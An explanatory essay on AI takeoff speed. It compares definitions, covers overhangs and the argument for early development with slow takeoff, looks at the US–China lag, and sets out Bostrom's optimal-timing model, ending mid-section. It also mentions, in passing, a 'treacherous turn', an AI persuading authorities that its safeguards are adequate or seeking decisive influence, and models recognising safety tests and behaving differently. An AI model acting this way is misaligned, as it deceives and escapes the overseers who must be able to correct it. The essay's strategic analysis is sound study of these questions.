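# How fast an AI takeoff should be, and what to aim for after AGI

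## What takeoff speed means, and what counts as a realistic best case

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's argument and gave the field much of the vocabulary it still uses. He compared human-level AI to a station that a train might pass without slowing down.

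Researchers disagree about how long an AI takeoff will last and how long it should last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that the early literature discussed the second question less. Both disagreements are hard to follow without definitions, because people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoffs are often measuring different things.

### The basic terms

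Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive, while takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances once it is at or near that level. A person can hold any combination of views on the two. For example, someone might expect AGI to be thirty years away but superintelligence to follow it within a week.

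None of these definitions is universal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The wording of a definition can change forecasts a good deal. In one large survey of AI researchers discussed in the report, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median forecast for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap reflects the difference between having a capability and putting it to use, a distinction that also matters in the argument about takeoff.

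### Measuring by the clock

Bostrom measured takeoff in ordinary clock time, starting when a system is roughly human-level and ending when it is "strongly" superintelligent, by which he meant vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He sorted the possibilities into three bands:

- a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

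The bands differ in what people could do in the time available. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test each more powerful system before building the next. In a takeoff of a few days, nobody outside the leading project could do much, so the details of that project would matter enormously.

Underneath the bands is a simple equation, which the researcher Katja Grace sets out in her reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*:

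rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, progress is twice as fast. Bostrom emphasized a point he called crossover, beyond which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. After crossover, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. When the improvements are to AI software, this is now usually called a software feedback loop. The equation is true by definition, so it isn't enough to predict how fast a takeoff would be, but it separates the two quantities a forecaster has to estimate.

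Other writers also define takeoff speed by how long it takes, but set different thresholds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count days, weeks or months as fast, and years or decades as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme and "slow" in theirs. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes days or even hours.

### Measuring by world output

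In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend), proposed a test based on world economic output rather than human-level AI. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

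The world economy now takes about 25 years to double, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic acceleration in history. His test is whether the world goes through a period of growth this fast before growth becomes even faster.

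Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, checked how often the economy had failed the test, scaled to each era's normal doubling time. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled over any earlier period of 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though this case is less certain because the records are fairly sparse. The Industrial Revolution passed the test, so it was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

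The test also leaves out the possibility that world output never doubles within a year, even after AGI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth never accelerates to a very high level. Superintelligent machines could still exist in such a world.

### One trajectory, three verdicts

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose laboratories build AGI in year 0 and superintelligence in year 6. AI contributes very little to the economy at first because the early systems are expensive and companies are slow to adopt them. But its output quadruples every year. Human output stays at 100, and total output is the sum of human and AI output.

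| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 101.6 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 106.4 | 5% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 125.6 | 18% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 202.4 | 61% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 509.6 | 152% |

This takeoff lasts six years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. It is fast by Christiano's test, because the first one-year doubling begins about halfway between years 4 and 5, when total output is 150, and output had grown by only half in the previous four years.

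The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point in general terms: if AI's share of the economy starts tiny and grows exponentially, AI will barely register in output until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post calculates the boundary between slow and fast takeoffs. If AI output triples each year instead of quadrupling, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was close to zero, so the economy has almost doubled over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output makes the takeoff "slow". If AI output only doubles each year, total output never quite doubles within a year, so the test can't classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

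Real economies would depart from this arithmetic in both directions. People and AI systems may produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would raise output earlier and make the takeoff slower on Christiano's measure. But if developers put a large share of their AI systems to work on AI research, progress could speed up long before AI output rivalled human output.

The results can also be reversed. Suppose AI that is still below human level doubles world output over four years, and then the first AGI becomes superintelligent over a weekend. That takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test but falls in Bostrom's fastest band.

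The word "slow" is also misleading because a takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense may deliver superintelligence sooner. If weaker AI systems are already speeding up research and investment, capabilities are higher at every date than they would be if little happened before a sudden breakthrough. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes the terms "long duration" and "short duration" instead, with duration measured from one level of capability to another. Those terms would be clearer, but the older ones have stuck.

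### Continuity and concentration

In a continuous takeoff, powerful AI develops without sudden jumps, roughly as people would have expected from past progress. Grace measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast, because a smooth curve can be steep.

Alexander gives a good example: an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, with no break in the trend. It reaches 73 after six years and 219 after seven. An observer with crude instruments would notice little for most of that time, then see the machine go from below the human average to beyond any human within a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has made this objection to Christiano, arguing that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once someone knows which quantity to plot, and still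 surprise the people living through it.

A long takeoff can include sudden jumps in capability. One cause is an overhang, meaning unused computing power or other inputs that suddenly become useful when someone finds a new method or when development resumes after a halt. Capabilities might improve sharply in a month and then slowly for fifteen years.

Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on how far back the observer looks. Bostrom reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another step of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. That would be a wild departure from the trend of the last century, but someone looking at all of human history might see it as the next step in a familiar pattern.

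Older arguments about "hard takeoff", or "foom", mixed up speed with a claim about power. Yudkowsky described a single system that improves so quickly that the rest of the world can't control it. Hanson rejected this because he doubted that one project would pull far ahead of all the others. He still argued that AI could make the economy double within months, though readers often took him to be predicting slow progress. In current terms, Yudkowsky's scenario is unipolar, with decisive power in the hands of one actor, and Hanson's is multipolar, with power spread over several. Speed may well affect which of these happens, but a fast takeoff isn't by definition either one.

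### In the laboratory and in the economy

An AI system may be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it for that job. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, who built a widely discussed model of takeoff, says that AI's capabilities and its impact on the world may advance at different speeds, because regulation and scarce equipment can hold back the impact. Sarma and colleagues likewise distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society.

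Davidson also used an earlier starting point. His main measure, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, runs from AI that could perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily perform all of them. He thought people disagreed more about the stretch from sub-human but hugely important AI up to human level. His interval therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. An estimate of three years for Davidson's interval doesn't conflict with an estimate of six months for Bostrom's, and adding them together gives a fuller picture than either gives alone.

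More recent forecasters divide the transition into finer milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which automates AI research as a whole. The last two are TED-AI, which surpasses top human experts in every cognitive field, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters can then ask how long each step takes and what might delay it. The answers are sensitive to their assumptions. In one AI Futures Project estimate, changing only the assumption about how quickly AI systems gain good research judgement increases the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

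### The objection to output

Kokotajlo, who had tested Christiano's definition against history, came to think that output was the wrong thing to measure. He argued that what matters for reducing the risks from AI is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out. Growth in world output might speed up years before or after that point.

He expects control to be lost before the whole economy accelerates. For the economy to accelerate, AI has to be cheaper than human labour in many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas gaining decisive political influence might take only one very capable system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run. Governments or companies might also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case those systems would barely affect economic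 output. An AI working against its developers might only need to persuade the authorities that its safeguards were adequate.

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. One critic weakened the parallel by replying that growth in the leading European countries was already unusual by 1700, which a world total would conceal. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that each generation could spread before a substantially better one appeared.

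Kokotajlo's own proposal was to call a takeoff slower the more these conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, many people are worried about the risks, several projects are near the front, their AI systems differ from one another, and the world has already become strange. This definition captures what people hope to get from a slow takeoff, but it is hard to measure. It also includes the supposed benefits of slowness, so nobody could use it to test whether slowness brings them.

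The researcher Tobias Baumann suggested another way to account for the human side, which is to measure takeoff speed against something other than calendar time. Political time, for example, is measured by the rate of social change. Two years might be plenty for a legislature that is already paying attention, but far too little for one that has yet to hold a hearing.

Clock time between levels of capability is the least bad of these measures for planning, because laws, treaties and safety research take months or years. Christiano's test gives a result only once output is doubling, which may be too late to act on. From here on, unless another measure is named, "fast" and "slow" refer to clock time, and "slow" means years or longer.

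### Three readings of the most realistic best case

Even once speed is defined, "the most realistic good outcome" is ambiguous. It might mean the speed most common among futures that go well, the speed at which things are most likely to go well, or the best outcome that some actor's choices could make more likely. People who agree on every probability can still give different answers if they interpret the phrase differently.

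Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 0.8 chance of happening and a 0.3 chance of going well if it does. A slow takeoff has a 0.2 chance of happening and a 0.8 chance of going well if it does.

| Takeoff | Probability | Chance of going well | Probability that it happens and goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The total chance of a good outcome is 0.40, and fast takeoffs account for 0.24 of it. So 60 percent of the good futures are fast ones, even though a slow takeoff is far safer, because fast takeoffs are much more likely. If neither kind of takeoff became more or less likely to go well, most good futures would still be fast unless the probability of a fast takeoff fell below about 0.73.

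**The typical good outcome.** Knowing that most good futures are fast is useful for preparation. If things turn out well, they will probably have done so under severe time pressure, so people should write the emergency plans and do the safety research for that world in advance. But this doesn't show that a fast takeoff is desirable. Most good futures could be fast simply because most futures are fast, even if a slower takeoff would be more likely to go well.

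**The safest speed.** Comparing 0.3 with 0.8 helps show which takeoff speed society should prefer if it could choose, but the actual figures are disputed. For instance, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff is more likely overall to end well but is not unambiguously safer. Even if we knew which speed was safer, we might not know whether anyone could bring it about.

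**The reachable outcome.** A decisionmaker needs to know how much each option would change the total. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that a decisionmaker learns little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign for pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance) would raise the chance of a slow takeoff from 0.2 to 0.3. The total chance of a good outcome would then rise from 0.40 to 0.45. If the same money spent on alignment research would raise a fast takeoff's chance of going well from 0.3 to 0.4, the total would rise to 0.48. Preparing for the more dangerous speed is the better choice here, because that speed is more likely. If the campaign could raise the chance of a slow takeoff to 0.4,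 the total would reach 0.50 and pacing would be the better choice.

A campaign for a slow takeoff can also do damage. If it holds back only the careful developers, careless ones will lead if a fast takeoff happens anyway, and the chance of a fast takeoff going well might drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Even if the campaign raised the chance of a slow takeoff to 0.3, the overall chance of a good outcome would then be 0.38, lower than without the campaign.

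These sums assume that a slow takeoff brought about on purpose would go as well as slow takeoffs in general, which might not be true. Slow takeoffs may tend to go well because the worlds that get them already have cooperative governments and patient companies. If so, slowing AI down in a less cooperative world would help less than the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 suggests. A planner needs to know the effect of causing a slow takeoff, which is harder to estimate than how often slow takeoffs end well.

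What is reachable also depends on who is trying to reach it. A government that can set binding rules for every developer in its territory has options that a single laboratory lacks, and the laboratory has options that a single researcher lacks. Even if all three accepted the same probabilities, it could be right for the government to work towards a slow takeoff while the researcher prepares for a fast one. Alexander argues that the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should concentrate on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

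## Why a slow takeoff is thought safer

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably go better than a fast one, mainly because people would do much more safety work during it. Before AGI exists, nobody knows quite what form it will take, so researchers may spend years on a problem that never comes up. In a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable.

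The two authors put even more weight on the number of people who would join the safety effort. If AGI were visibly on its way, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total effort might grow to hundreds of times what came before. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't always speed it up, but a slower takeoff also leaves more time for that research.

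Power would probably stay more dispersed, too. A company that built AGI would likely license copies of it, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that a multipolar outcome is better overall, but they expected it to keep something like the existing balance of power for a while and to make the world less vulnerable to the failure of any single system. One such failure is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to have to.

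### Working for one speed and preparing for the other

They concluded that anyone who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one, but that safety researchers working in advance should mostly prepare for a fast one, because few other people would have time to help.

Both can be right, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose researchers would complete 100 years of work in time for a fast takeoff and 10,000 in time for a slow one, and that a given percentage increase in work does the same good in either case. Ten extra years of work would add 10 percent to the total for a fast takeoff but only 0.1 percent for a slow one. Preparing for a fast takeoff would then be the better use of those ten years unless its probability was below about 1 percent.

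This reasoning is weaker if alignment is so hard that no realistic amount of early work could make a fast takeoff safe. A reader raised this point in the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, and another commenter replied that it called for only a modest adjustment, since nobody had robust arguments about how hard alignment would be.

Decisions about the direction of the whole field can change the speed of takeoff itself. The essay's example is "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because they thought people would struggle to understand or control it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that such a system might also have difficulty redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. If slow takeoffs are much safer, the design that is harder to understand could be the better choice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried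 that safety researchers who kept drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

### Altman's case for starting early

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, considered the four combinations of short or long timelines with a slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. Shorter timelines seemed to them to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang.

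The claim that a slow takeoff is safer was part of a wider strategy in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from how people used them, so that society would have more than one chance to get things right. Developers would also slow down together at critical points. He expected the last stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly.

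Altman didn't spell out the argument, so Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to reconstruct it. They did not work at OpenAI and had not spoken to its leaders. Neither of them fully accepted the case, though they found it stronger than they had expected. In their version it has four premises:

- a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one;
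- a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon;
- time during takeoff is worth more than time before it;
- people can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

They conceded that a later AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, since the world would have the same time during takeoff and more time beforehand. So the case for hurrying depends on the claim that waiting makes takeoff faster.

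### Has progress been continuous?

Continuity matters because safety methods have to carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Developers hope to use each model to help align its successor, and this is less likely to work if the successor is far more capable.

Progress has been fairly smooth so far, at least on average. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. This new method therefore more than doubled the rate of progress without producing an obvious leap.

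An average over many tests could still hide a sudden gain in one dangerous ability. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that there can be "phase changes" between models, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. For instance, a safety test might give reliable results for years and then become useless once models can recognise that they are taking it. Smooth progress before that point wouldn't necessarily show that the change was coming.

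### How many developers would have to agree

Hadshar and Lintz gave several reasons why coordination might be easier early on. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most openly supported safety work. Training needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Over time, profits would attract more companies, and employees would leave to found rivals.

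Some of this has already happened. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic had the highest score on one widely used index, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored above the best Chinese model. In Epoch AI's data, which also include xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are within roughly a year of the frontier. An agreement that covered all these companies would need at least nine participants in two rival countries.

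The early start may have caused some of this competition. In the discussion of Altman's essay, one critic argued that OpenAI had greatly intensified the race by releasing ChatGPT, which shortened timelines and made coordination harder. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding things up.

The premise looks better when judged by whether leading developers are willing to slow down. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, and OpenAI has said it will hold back further scaling on its own if needed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted roughly this response once the danger was close enough to see. But El Financiero adds that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing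 seems willing to follow.

### How far rivals lag

The front-runners' lead limits how long they can slow down alone before someone overtakes them. Most estimates put China about half a year behind the United States. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers have tightened their defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

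Other reports say China has almost caught up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models. El Financiero says Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model.

These findings are less at odds with a lag of several months than they seem. Seven months of progress on Epoch's index is about eight points, and leading models score above 150, so a seven-month lag can look like a gap of only about 5 percent. Easy tests can also hide differences. In a trial described by El Financiero, seven models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Such a task can't show which model is best at harder work. The prices did differ widely, with Kimi K3 doing the job for $11.91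 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make coordination harder because their developers can't recall them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from the three months it estimated earlier. But it also puts the gap at eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

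Differences like this can arise because developers release new models only every few weeks or months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the leading model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all, and each method gives a different answer. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

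A lead of six or seven months doesn't leave much room for a unilateral slowdown, but the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If that is right, the followers would slow down somewhat when the leaders did. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

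### The overhang argument

The other reason to expect a slower takeoff from an early start is the supply of computing power. Suppose researchers stopped working on AI for twenty years while chip makers kept halving the price of computation every two and a half years. Computation would become 256 times cheaper, so what once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion. Anyone who then found the right method could build an extremely powerful system almost at once. If the research had continued, developers would have used each improvement in chips as it arrived and reached each level of capability in turn.

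Altman's wording confused some readers, who pointed out that if AGI arrives very soon, developers will still have plenty of room to increase their use of computing power, so short timelines would mean a large overhang. His claim makes more sense as a comparison between continuing research and stopping it. AGI could be ten years away because it takes ten years of steady work, or because everyone stops for ten years and then succeeds almost immediately. The overhang would be much larger after the ten-year stop.

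The example of the twenty-year halt comes from a debate over *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), an article in which the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Altman of contradicting himself. Lovely argued that if spare computing power is dangerous, someone worried about it shouldn't try to expand the world's supply of chips. He later added in the comments that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals during 2025.

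Altman's defenders replied that chips are dangerous when they sit idle until a new method can use them. If developers use every new chip immediately, they argued, continuous feedback helps them discover problems along the way. His critics thought the supply of chips was the main limit on a fast takeoff, so making more would remove that limit.

One participant in the debate used two thought experiments to show that hastening AI is different from slowing takeoff. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on as before, AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would happen at the same speed. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. An early start therefore slows takeoff only when it brings AI research forward relative to the chips, money or other inputs that would otherwise accumulate.

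The computation used to train leading models has grown quickly since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, some 24 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Methods have also improved quickly. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher on Epoch's index with roughly an eighth of the computation. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about matched Grok 4 with less than one-eightieth of Grok 4's computation. These ratios are rough, because Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and Moonshot may have learned from American models.

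Using chips as soon as they become available may still leave an overhang, because last year's largest computing clusters can produce much more capable systems with this year's methods. An early start may reduce the overhang that comes from leaving cheap hardware unused, but the world would remain exposed to another kind, in which a new idea suddenly makes existing hardware far more productive.

The overhang argument is also a common objection to pausing. If governments limited the size of training runs but let chip production continue, the hardware available for a larger run would keep growing. One participant in the debate over Altman's chip plans warned that a cap of 10²⁶ operations, kept for a decade or more, would make it easy for a rogue developer to build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

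But a pause could cover chips too. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post thought that factories would be easier to coordinate than software, because chip making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few governments or companies could slow it for everyone. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, which gives this view some support. Research into better methods would be harder to stop, but limits on chips would probably slow it too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

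### What a month is worth

Even if an early start lengthens takeoff, it leaves less time before takeoff begins. Hadshar and Lintz thought this tradeoff could be worthwhile because some kinds of work go better once powerful systems exist. Safety researchers can run experiments on the systems, governments can regulate something they can see, and ordinary people can learn how to use them and guard against their harms.

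The trade can be written as an inequality. Let *v* be the value of a month during takeoff, measured in months before takeoff. Giving up *a* months beforehand to gain *b* months during takeoff is worthwhile if

*v* × *b* > *a*.

One commenter on the post applied the same idea to a pause. Suppose better chips account for half of AI progress and better methods for the other half. During a six-month pause on research, chips would still improve enough to provide three months' worth of progress, which would happen very quickly once the pause ended. The pause would add six months now but remove three later, so it would be worthwhile only if *v* were less than 2. Another commenter guessed that *v* was about 10 for alignment research, which would make the pause counterproductive. But a *v* of 10 wouldn't justify bringing AGI forward by a year if that lengthened takeoff by only one month, because *v*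 would have to be more than 12.

Nobody has measured *v*, and it probably differs between kinds of work. Some evidence suggests it is well above 1 for alignment research. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, recalled that a few years earlier AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about human values. Developers instead built large language models, which learn a great deal about human preferences from their training text. Safety researchers who had prepared for game-playing agents would have been working on the wrong kind of system, much as Cotton-Barratt and Ord feared.

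OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own work. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety research had come from working with its most capable models, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company learns from releasing systems in stages rather than from theory alone. This is plausible, but OpenAI makes money from releasing systems, so its claim deserves somewhat less weight. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Altman's essay to an ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

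The evidence that a slow takeoff helps the public adapt is weaker. People can adapt only to what they encounter, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described an "immense" gap between how most people used AI and what it could already do. A slow takeoff also gives some gradual harms more time to build up.

The case for hurrying in 2023 relied on the premise that time becomes more valuable as AI approaches human level. If that is true, it also favours slowing down later. A month of delay is most useful just before systems become dangerous, when researchers have the most relevant models to study. Altman's plan allowed for this, since he wanted developers to slow down at critical junctures. But nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and a developer who waits for the ideal moment may miss it.

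### Whether safety would keep up

Extra time makes AI safer only if people learn how to control it during that time. If each month with dangerous systems carried the same risk no matter how much researchers learned, a longer takeoff would increase the total risk.

Hadshar and Lintz's final premise, which they said was the part of the case they understood least, is that safety can keep pace. They expected leading companies to slow down if a test revealed dangerous abilities. They also described a plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. The plan assumes that checking such research is much easier than producing it, and that fairly narrow AI systems could produce it. Each generation of AI assistants would help build a better one. Because older models would align newer ones, the assistants wouldn't do much to advance frontier AI capabilities.

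A commenter on the post doubted that checking an AI's work would stay easy. People can judge the work of a system less intelligent than themselves, but once it surpasses them, they may have to ask questions whose answers they don't know. The system might also behave differently when it notices a test. Narrow assistants might not help much, because a general system could find gaps between their specialities.

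Developers already use AI heavily in research, but people still supply most of the judgement, so the results so far give only partial support to the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. An assistant that can run alignment experiments can usually also run experiments to make AI more capable, which weakens the claim that such assistants would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

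### Whether anyone can choose the speed

Another critic of the reconstruction objected that companies can bring AGI forward, but nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One of the post's authors agreed that companies probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff speed.

Another commenter considered what a company should do if it doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the first, the technology leads to a fast takeoff whatever anyone does, and alignment is very hard. Humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the second, overhangs strongly affect takeoff and alignment is merely tricky, so the chance is 5 percent if companies hold back and 50 percent if they accelerate. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with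 acceleration and 3 percent with holding back.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the commenter's guess that an early start would raise the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent where overhangs matter. If acceleration instead drew in more competitors and lowered that chance from 5 to 4 percent, the average chance of survival would be 2 percent for accelerating and 3 percent for holding back.

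## The case for going fast

Altman wanted an early start partly because he thought it would lead to a slower takeoff. Other writers think delay is harmful in itself, or worry about who will build superintelligence if careful developers hold back. Some of these arguments are reasons to reach AGI soon, but not reasons to move rapidly from AGI to superintelligence.

### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and restore the old to youthful health, so people alive today might live much longer if someone builds it fairly soon. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them before long.

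His simplest model supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If the launch went wrong, everyone would die immediately. When the only choices are launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

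(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on reversing ageing. If success gave people only 20 extra years, it would be 33 percent.

Even a risk below the threshold would be foolish to take if waiting could reduce it cheaply. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to wait is then

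*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. Roughly speaking, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it prevents more expected deaths from AI than the one person in 40 who will die that year anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

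| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are mostly shorter when safety research is very slow, because waiting then achieves little, or very fast, because the research is soon finished.

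Other assumptions change the numbers but not this pattern. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, falls to 6.7 years if life after AGI is also twice as good, and goes back up to 8.4 years if extra years of life also gradually lose some of their value. Launching after that best wait of 8.4 years still leaves about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

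### When a pause is worth most

So far the model treats every year of safety research as equally productive. Like Hadshar and Lintz, Bostrom thinks this research will be more productive once powerful systems exist. He suggests that risk might fall at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months after AGI, 25 percent for the following year and 5 percent for the five years after that.

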